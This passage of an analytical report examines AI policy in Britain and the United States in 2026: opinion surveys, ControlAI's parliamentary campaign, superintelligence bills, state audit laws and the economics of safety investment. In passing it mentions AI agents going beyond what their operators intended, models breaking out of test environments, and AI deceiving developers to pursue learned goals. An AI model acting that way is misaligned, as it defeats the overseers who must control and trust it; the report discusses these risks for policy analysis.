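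Before that question, Teneo randomly split the public respondents into six groups of about 330. Five groups each read a different argument for AI, 126 to 144 words long, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain.

| Argument for AI | Support for more use of AI | p-value against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | |
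| Better public services | 56% | 0.008 |
| Easier everyday life | 52% | 0.08 |
| National economic success | 48% | 0.51 |
| Higher incomes | 46% | 0.93 |
| Rules and safeguards will manage the risks | 45% | 0.98 |

The argument about public services raised support by about 10 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 18. The effect remained statistically significant after correcting for testing five arguments at once. When Teneo asked people why they liked the argument, they mostly mentioned the National Health Service, for example shorter waiting times. Similarly, 64 percent of MPs picked faster diagnosis and new treatments as the most persuasive of six social benefits.

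The argument about everyday life may have worked almost as well as the one about public services. It was less than 4 points behind, and with groups of this size a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be chance. Teneo's claim that only one argument really changed minds is therefore too strong. Support was also measured straight after people read the arguments, so the effect may not have lasted. The effect of the political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had disappeared about two months later.

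The reassurance about safety had no measurable effect, although 63 percent of its readers found it believable and 60 percent found it relevant to them. This is surprising if people hold back because they fear unsafe AI. Perhaps they already assumed there would be rules, or the text reminded them of dangers as much as it calmed them. With these sample sizes, it could also have raised or lowered support by up to 8 points without Teneo detecting the change. A company can't assume that describing safeguards will win people over, even when they believe the description.

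### Does the technology industry know what worries policymakers?

Teneo also asked 502 technology workers in Britain to guess what the public and MPs had chosen. They included software engineers, IT support staff and people in non-technical jobs at technology companies, so this was not a survey of AI developers.

Each person made six predictions, three about arguments in favour of AI, two about worries and one about reassurances. Nobody got all six right, fewer than 2 percent got more than half right, and 24 percent got none. Teneo's figures imply an average of about 1.3 correct answers, compared with 1.0 for random guessing. Senior staff did slightly worse than junior staff. When predicting which argument would best turn MPs against AI, 21 percent correctly named fraud and abuse.

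Teneo's scoring was harsh, because fraud and unpredictable harm were almost tied among MPs and anyone who guessed the runner-up got no credit. 44 percent of the professionals expected MPs to find one of the two safety arguments most persuasive, and 59 percent of MPs chose one. For the public, the professionals' figure was 36 percent and the actual figure was 47 percent. The professionals also had to predict what would persuade people to oppose AI, while the public had named AI's most important drawback, which need not be the same thing. The industry seems to underestimate how much weight others put on safety, but by less than Teneo's scores suggest.

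Three quarters of the professionals agreed that "even top decision-makers like MPs don't really understand AI". This is weak evidence of what MPs know, because acquiescence bias may have raised the figure and these respondents had just shown that they were poor judges of what MPs think. But it suggests that many people in the industry expect to deal with lawmakers who know less than they do.

### National security practitioners

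*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people much closer to decisions about dangerous technology, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people still serving in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and support from the Future of Life Institute. Of the respondents, 93 percent had worked on AI policy in some way, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

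*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports survey answers to unusually specific questions about catastrophe. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. This scenario is close to the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) would arrive by 2032.

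Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI, and 61 percent estimated the actual risk to be at or above their limit. Only 40 percent put the probability at 5 percent or more, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 21 percent must have put it below 5 percent but still at or above their limit. They disagree with people who want to push ahead about how much risk is acceptable, and not only about how large the risk is.

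They worried more about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. Seventy-two percent ranked such misuse, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to US national security. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' panel likewise chose weapons and cyberattacks most often. Among the 42 people who answered additional questions on cybersecurity, 93 percent favoured mandatory rules to reduce the risks.

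Presenters sometimes overstated the survey's results. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although two thirds had not predicted this. A panellist said that 70 percent thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons and that 33 percent thought it would do so within two to three years. These cannot be separate groups, because the percentages add up to 103. The Institute for Security and Technology more plausibly reports that 70 percent expect a meaningful increase within three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey, so each person accounts for 4 percentage points.

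The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, so the officials who responded did not yet know about the summer's incidents and may be more worried now. The results also do not describe the average official, because nearly all respondents had already worked on AI policy, and people who consider AI important may have been more willing to complete a 70-question survey on it.

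### What members of Congress say in public

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys under their own names, but they often speak in public. A blogger used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took human-level AI, how concerned they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 members appeared to take human-level AI seriously. The search found no substantive statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

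The blogger checked the published quotations and some of the scores, but admits that the scores are noisy. Some of the published examples rest on a generous reading. One member is listed for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, which someone could say without expecting AI ever to match human intelligence. Around a third of the listed members seemed worried mainly about losing a race with China. They took powerful AI seriously but showed little concern that its makers might lose control of it.

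Party made little difference to whether members of Congress took human-level AI seriously, although most of those with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats. Three of the members with the strongest interest in safety had technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Their technical knowledge may have made them worried, but people already interested in AI are also more likely to study it.

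Members have many reasons not to talk about risks they understand, so their silence is not evidence of ignorance. They may sit on committees that deal with farming or veterans, or they may not want to annoy colleagues, donors or the White House. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues, so members had little to gain from a speech about it. If 40 out of 100 members understood the risks but only 10 of them had a reason to mention them, a search of public statements would find 10 informed members and miss 30. The search would also miss remarks made in a closed briefing or on a web page that the model did not find.

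The Institute for Security and Technology reports, for example, that respondents to the national security survey strongly favoured mandatory regulation in their anonymous answers, but that this had not led to broad public calls for it. A search of their speeches would have underestimated their concern.

A statement is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a member's staff may have written it. The scores are better evidence of what members think is worth saying. If the same search a year later found 100 members discussing loss of control, the subject would clearly have become more important in Congress, even if nobody knew how many members had already understood it.

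### A campaigner's impression of British parliamentarians

Politicians may reveal gaps in their knowledge in private that they would hide in public. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, when she was a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had occasionally used a chatbot for a simple task, such as help with a speech.

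That would be roughly 56 to 60 people, but García Martínez describes no test or questionnaire behind the estimate. She had to judge from conversations in which she did much of the explaining, and someone else might have separated "somewhat familiar" from "well informed" differently. Her job was to inform politicians about AI risk, so she had a reason to notice how little they knew. The finding also supports the case for more briefings.

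The people she met were also not a random sample. She began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, who probably knew more than average. Later she contacted others without an introduction, and those who agreed to meet may have done so because they wanted to learn the basics. These two effects would bias the sample in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was larger.

Her examples are more informative than her percentage because they show what people misunderstood. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks. But the board might not know about the risk, or most of the harm might fall on people outside the company. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A system could deceive people without being either if deception helped it reach a goal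 it had learned in training. A staff member said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. Someone with that impression can use AI regularly and still see no reason to worry about losing control of it.

These meetings all took place before the incidents of summer 2026. A politician who has since read about Hugging Face may no longer think of AI as a recipe book, but could easily still believe that boards prevent such accidents.

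### Who tells policymakers about AI?

Politicians don't need to be experts if they can get reliable advice, so their sources matter as much as their own knowledge. García Martínez found that MPs typically had three to five staff members, many of whom mainly helped constituents. Members of the House of Lords often had less support. Few of these offices could spare anyone to study AI. Several people told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

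Even national security officials, who have far more staff, described the same dependence. One respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation". Another thought policymakers were badly equipped to tell hype from technical reality. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The survey's published results do not show how many respondents shared these individual views, but they come from people with direct experience of the problem, including some who would gain nothing from admitting it.

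Developers know more about their models than regulators do. If a developer says that a model is safe to release and the government cannot test the claim, officials have to trust the developer, delay the release without good evidence, or ask someone else. An official can learn what loss of control means in an hour's briefing, but finding out whether a particular model would break out of its test environment requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

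Among the state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed, Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. On social and ethical questions, members of both parties put academics second on average. In 2019, Idaho passed a law on algorithms that estimate whether a defendant can safely await trial at home. The head of a trade group for bail insurers played a central part in drafting it. Such algorithms threatened the insurers' business by making it easier to release people without bail, but he reasonably objected that nobody could see how they weighed the evidence. Legislators who know little about the subject will struggle to tell when an adviser with a financial interest is right.

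AI is becoming a source of advice for policymakers. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. Twenty-seven percent said that AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, and six in ten used it at least once a day. Their most common use was background research on policies and issues, at 42 percent. Policymakers who ask a chatbot about AI regulation are getting information from a product whose maker has a stake in the rules.

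## Do policymakers act on public concern and on briefings?

Briefings have persuaded many British parliamentarians to call for rules on the most powerful AI systems, but by 1 December 2026 the government had not announced a bill to create such rules. In the United States, California enacted laws on independent safety checks, while the White House relied on a voluntary framework. Formal consultations seem to have changed little in the three countries researchers have compared. British ministers responded faster to the incidents of summer 2026 than they had to voters or campaigners, although the incidents changed ministers' statements more than companies' obligations.

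### Who replies when a government asks?

In a public consultation, a government publishes questions or a draft policy and invites anyone to comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared AI consultations in three countries that published the comments they received.

| Country | Subject | Open for comment | Comments | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of published comments) |
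| United States | Models that anyone can download | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) |
| Colombia | National plan for ethical AI | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) |

Aaronson and Moreno point out that less than 1 percent of each population responded. The actual share was far smaller. In the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, about one in a million sent a comment.

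The small response matters more because the respondents chose to take part and may not have resembled the wider public. Of the 241 individuals who commented in the United States, 81 were anonymous, and this group strongly favoured letting anyone download and modify AI models. Aaronson and Moreno think the consultation mostly reached people who already had a stake in the dispute over open models. In polls, a majority of Americans say the government does too little to regulate AI, but an official who read only these comments would have learned little about that majority.

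The American and Colombian governments also made it hard to reply. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media five days before the deadline and did not attach the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. Australia tried harder to get replies, holding 12 online and in-person events that drew 549 participants. Its consultation also coincided with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to demand money back from people on welfare. The scandal may have made more Australians want to comment.

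Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the plan doesn't show where. The American agency wrote in its report that it had asked for comments, but didn't explain how they had influenced the report. Australia's government published an account of what it had heard, responded to some suggestions individually and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The group worked until September 2024.

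Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That is harsh on Australia, because the expert group was a response to people's requests for specialist oversight. The paper's method also can't identify a government that read the comments carefully and disagreed, or one whose draft already contained what most people wanted. But unless officials explain what they did with the comments, commenters can't distinguish either case from being ignored. Aaronson and Moreno cite a study in which an average of 32 percent of people across OECD countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions from a consultation.

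### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, the campaign group where García Martínez worked, began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. About three employees briefed them on the risk of extinction and asked each to sign a statement. Signatories call superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

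*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the results. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the people who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

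That success rate can't explain all the signatures. If ControlAI had held exactly 160 meetings, each with a different person who had not yet signed, it would have gained about 78 signatures. Many of the other signers probably signed by email or before their meeting began, since the rate excludes such people. Some of them may have been worried about AI before ControlAI wrote to them. People who agree to a meeting about extinction are also probably more open to the argument than those who decline, so the rate would probably fall if ControlAI tried to brief everyone.

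Emails from ordinary citizens contributed less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with roughly five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature among people who were not yet supporters. The emails may still have been worth sending, because each takes a volunteer only a few minutes, while a meeting takes up an employee's time. But these figures are not evidence that pressure from constituents persuaded most of the signatories.

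### How impressive are 125 signatures?

After comparing the campaign with eight others, lgonza and the co-author concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and that donors should give it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The two disclose all of this and invited criticism. They chose the eight campaigns themselves, and they say all eight were relatively successful.

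Several of the comparisons are weak evidence about speed. One campaign recruited local councillors and another collected pledges from voters. Results UK, a charity that campaigns on international development, has existed for 40 years, so its average yearly recruitment is a poor guide to its early performance. Campaigns usually win over their most sympathetic supporters first, which makes young campaigns look fast.

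ControlAI's average of 94 parliamentarians a year includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. The ranking changes if one counts only MPs, using the figures in lgonza's post and assuming that half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | A motion for a climate law |
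| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | A climate and nature bill |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | A statement on superintelligence |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two, but its task was harder. About 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 organisations supported The Big Ask, and signing its motion committed an MP to very little. The People's Pledge campaigned for something 61 percent of the public already wanted. lgonza found only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI by the time ControlAI began.

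The claim that ControlAI was more efficient than Zero Hour is also uncertain. ControlAI gained about 31 signatories a year for each employee who dealt with parliamentarians. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two such employees, or between 22 and 45 for each. Which group did better therefore depends on how one job at Zero Hour is counted. Zero Hour also relied on volunteers and 75,000 registered supporters, whose time these figures leave out.

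Even so, three people with no contacts persuaded dozens of politicians to put their names to an unfamiliar and alarming claim. The campaign is good evidence that parliamentarians will listen to a briefing, but not that they will change the law.

### Why a signature is not a law

Signing ControlAI's statement doesn't commit a parliamentarian to vote for any particular bill. About 46 MPs make up only 7 percent of the House of Commons, and backbenchers (MPs who are not ministers) have little control over what it debates.

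The supporters did get Parliament to discuss the subject. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would possibly create the first legal definition of superintelligence if it passed.

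By September, the bill had reached the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the authorities. A definition based on capabilities is hard to enforce on its own, since a developer might learn that a system meets it only after building it.

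ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore also covers earlier steps. Ministers would have to track who uses large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to set precautions against improving four skills that AI might use without real human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. If a company materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the company was helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk or had unreasonably gone ahead.

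The draft bans one activity outright: letting AI systems carry out much of AI research without a person approving each important stage. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and individuals could go to prison for life. These provisions would affect work that leading developers are doing now, so a government that shares the fear of superintelligence could still hesitate to pass them.

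The bill had little chance of becoming law because it came from an individual lawmaker rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such private member's bills very rarely pass, because parliamentary time is short and they usually lack government support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Mondaq notes that MPs often use private members' bills to draw attention to an issue.

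Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back the ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter had fewer signatures than ControlAI's milder statement, which had collected 93 in Westminster by May, but over a much longer period. The government said the bill was not the right approach. But it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November.

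The Big Ask campaign shows how signatures can lead to a law. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. The signatures helped because ministers adopted the idea and gave it their own time and votes. ControlAI's supporters have not yet persuaded ministers to do the same.

### Who gets to meet ministers?

ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers, while AI companies met ministers. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry. ControlAI had about one such meeting. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI, industry had 314 meetings, about five a week, and outnumbered other voices 8.7 to 1.

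That ratio would fit 314 meetings with industry and 36 with everyone else, which matches the post's total of 350. But according to the same post, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. With 28, the ratio would be about 11 to 1. On either figure, ministers met companies far more often than they met anyone else.

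A count of meetings shows who had the chance to persuade a minister, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Companies might have come to discuss a new data centre, a government contract or training for workers, and some might have asked for stricter rules while others asked for none. A technology department is also likely to meet many technology companies. lgonza acknowledges that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but gives no comparison with, say, how often energy ministers meet energy companies.

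The records behind the count also leave out informal contact and meetings with ordinary MPs or ministers' political advisers. Industry's real advantage could therefore be larger than the figures indicate, but much of ControlAI's work would be missing from them too.

Influence would be easier to see if a policy changed after particular meetings. Britain may be one case. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and people expected an AI bill in 2024, but none appeared. Lobbying may have stopped it, but the government also had reasons of its own, since it hoped AI would help the economy grow. In the House of Lords on 16 July 2026, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute.

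Companies and their opponents can also spend money on elections, but spending totals, like counts of meetings, don't show whether policymakers were influenced. Donors often support candidates who already agree with them, so a candidate who votes as a donor would like might have voted the same way without the money.

### What American lawmakers passed and refused

American states have moved further than Congress. In spring 2026, the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for a bill that would make large developers employ outside auditors, publish how they manage risk and report whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers modelled it on California's legislation and New York's RAISE Act. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged states to align their laws in this way, to create what would in effect be a national standard.

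A vote for regulation is therefore not always a defeat for the industry. A company may prefer one moderate set of rules to many different ones, or hope that a modest law will prevent a stricter one. It may also sincerely want its competitors to take the same precautions. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to ask for mandatory national safety rules.

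California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills shortly before that. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from selling the audits it covers. Neither requires a kill switch, unlike an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

These measures match some of what people tell pollsters they want, such as independent checks on dangerous models. They leave out the off switch, one of the most popular ideas in AI polls. The rejection of a ban on superintelligence less clearly goes against public opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban, and requiring audits while refusing a ban would come close to that preference.

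The proposals in Congress were more ambitious but less likely to succeed. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until the country had safety rules. The proposal would also create an agency to monitor advanced systems and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that break the rules, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Pinsent Masons considered the ban unlikely to succeed because it conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

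Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were also negotiating a narrower safety bill in September. People familiar with the talks called it the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections, but LaCasse thought even that chance might be remote.

The White House chose a voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models, although most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey had wanted such reviews to be compulsory. In August the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of the framework but did not publish the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

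### Do governments respond to voters, incidents or organised interests?

Congress did not act before the summer, even though most Americans already wanted more AI regulation. The most likely reason is that few voters ranked AI high enough for it to decide their vote. Congressman Bill Foster says AI is "consistently one of the top issues" when he talks to voters at home, but he is well known for his interest in AI, so people worried about it may seek him out.

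State legislatures fit this explanation better. The Illinois Senate voted before the Hugging Face break-in, so the vote wasn't a reaction to it. Public support probably made the vote politically safe for senators in both parties. But industry lobbyists also wanted a common standard, so the vote doesn't show what Illinois would have done if voters and companies had disagreed.

The timing of events in Britain suggests that policymakers responded to incidents. In July, ministers were still talking mainly about growth. On 7 September, the minister for AI told Parliament about a series of cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one reported by the AI Security Institute (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), from a committee of MPs, stated that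 recent incidents had damaged trust in AI.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal duty to report incidents and no power to stop unsafe development. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee recommended a law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause risky training, but ministers can reject these recommendations.

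On 30 November, Burnham told another parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. He also said AI had helped someone carry out a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

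Campaigners may still have influenced how the government acted on its alarm. The September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement, and he now plans to do so. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. But Burnham might have chosen AI as a G20 priority anyway, and he wants rules for keeping AI under control rather than the ban the letter called for. ControlAI's clearest advantage was that its supporters had proposed shutdown powers in March, so they already had something specific to argue for when the break-ins became news.

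Burnham also relied heavily on the government's own experts. The AI Security Institute tests models itself, so ministers don't have to rely entirely on what companies or campaigners tell them. Under the new plans, its access to the models still depends on the companies' cooperation. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only law he promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which 10 Downing Street says covers essential services, data centres and the reporting of serious attacks.

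The government's measures were milder than its words. Companies persuading ministers to avoid binding rules could explain this, but so could indecision within the government. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Writing a good law also takes time, and only five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face.

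The American government knew about the same incidents and reacted differently, so incidents can't be the whole explanation. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Burnham's and reports that the American counterpart to the AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly one eighth of the British budget. Public opinion doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since Lundgren and Tallberg found a clear preference for safety in both countries. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and a leader with that aim can see a break-in mainly as a reason to stay ahead.

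## Would market incentives alone lead developers to invest enough in safety?

Economic theory suggests that market incentives would lead developers to invest enough in preventing harm that customers notice, but probably not in preventing catastrophes. A developer has weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls on strangers, harm whose cost exceeds the company's assets, or harm that a rival seems likely to cause anyway. These conclusions come from arguments and mathematical models rather than data on what companies spend, so they depend on whether the assumptions are right.

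To an economist, a company invests enough in safety when one more dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm to everyone affected. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By this standard, a company can also invest too much. Delaying a system that would help doctors find cancer earlier, just to remove a tiny risk, may do more harm than it prevents.

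### The case for relying on the market

Companies that sell unsafe products tend to lose money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard argument, which economists developed for ordinary goods. Customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy from a competitor. Accidents also damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and strict regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for many years therefore has a financial reason to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all affiliated with OpenAI, so they had a stake in the AI industry.

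This argument may fit AI better than most products, because safe behaviour is a large part of what customers pay for. A shop that lets an AI agent order its stock needs the agent to follow instructions, stay within budget and leave unrelated files alone. Research that makes agents easier to control therefore helps developers sell them.

The risk of catastrophe seems to give developers an even stronger reason to be careful. A factory owner can live upstream of the pollution he causes, but an executive who released a system that might kill everyone would be risking his own life and his family's. On this view, developers make dangerous decisions mainly out of ignorance, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do. The remedy would then be research and testing rather than fines and taxes, which are meant for people who knowingly accept a danger for profit.

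Developers also don't capture all the benefits of AI. A scientist might pay $200 a month for a chatbot that helps her find a new drug, and patients would gain far more than that. If such benefits exceed the harm that developers don't pay for, a company seeking profit would develop AI too slowly. This is a good objection to slowing down all AI development, but a weaker one to particular precautions, because patients lose little when, for example, a company keeps its agents inside their test environment.

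Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues think these will rarely make a company less careful, and they point out that employees care about what their systems do to people. That view seems too optimistic, because a founder who believes a competitor would handle powerful AI badly may feel a moral duty to build it first.

Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they don't normally sell untested pills, which is evidence that competition and safety can coexist. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customer pressure together make carelessness expensive in established industries. We therefore can't tell from the drug industry what customer pressure would achieve on its own.

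### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers pay for their own safety, and other people sometimes benefit. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues use the recall to show that a product can injure pedestrians who never bought it. But drivers also want working brakes, so their demand protects pedestrians.

Some AI precautions protect the customer as well as outsiders, as a car's brakes do. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has usually also disobeyed its operator, and operators will pay to avoid that. Other precautions protect only outsiders. Courts buy pretrial risk software, for example, but Askell and colleagues point out that defendants suffer from its biases. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping with fraud does nothing for an honest customer, who may notice it only when the chatbot refuses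 a harmless request, and a criminal customer sees it as a defect.

Lawsuits can correct underinvestment in safety when injured people know who hurt them and can prove it. They work badly when many people are each harmed a little. If fake articles gradually make people distrust all online news, nobody can say which developer owes how much to whom. Lawsuits and boycotts are also unavailable to people not yet born whom AI may harm later.

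Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that both markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing the risk of extinction. Much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations, who have no vote in the country that pays. So even if markets underinvest, governments may not do better.

### Safety that buyers cannot check

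Markets can fail even when the customer is the one in danger. Suppose a careful developer spends $3 per customer each month on extra safety, and customers would pay $5 for it if they could confirm it was real. Both sides would gain. But if a careless competitor can make the same claim, customers have no reason to pay either company more, and the careful one loses $3 per customer.

An independent certificate could solve this without any law. If it cost less than $2 per customer, the careful company would have a reason to buy one. But a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. Askell and colleagues argue that failures in neural networks, the type of software behind modern AI, are hard to predict even for people who understand the technical details. A developer may believe that a dangerous system is safe. Regulators face the same difficulty and may write rules that are too strict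 or too loose, so poor information weakens the case for both regulation and markets.

Customers can also wait and see which products fail. This is a sensible way to learn about wrong answers, but not about irreversible harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a mathematical model to determine when a developer would test for harm to society. In the model, a company has a new AI program with uncertain side effects. It can release the program to everyone at once, or first try it on a few people and learn exactly how harmful it is. The company collects the program's whole benefit by charging users its full value, but it suffers the harm only as one member of society.

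Suppose there are nine households plus the developer, the total benefit is 100, and the expected harm is 30 for each of the ten. The developer compares 100 with its own 30 and releases the program untested. Society as a whole compares 100 with 300 and would want a test. In general, if B is the total benefit, h the expected harm to each member of society and N the number of households, the developer tests only when

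h > B,

while testing is best for society whenever

h > B / (N + 1).

The developer and society both prefer to release the program at once when the expected harm is very small, and to test it first when it is very large. They disagree in between, and the range of disagreement grows with the population. After the harm becomes known, they again disagree in a middle range, where the developer keeps selling a program that society would be better off without.

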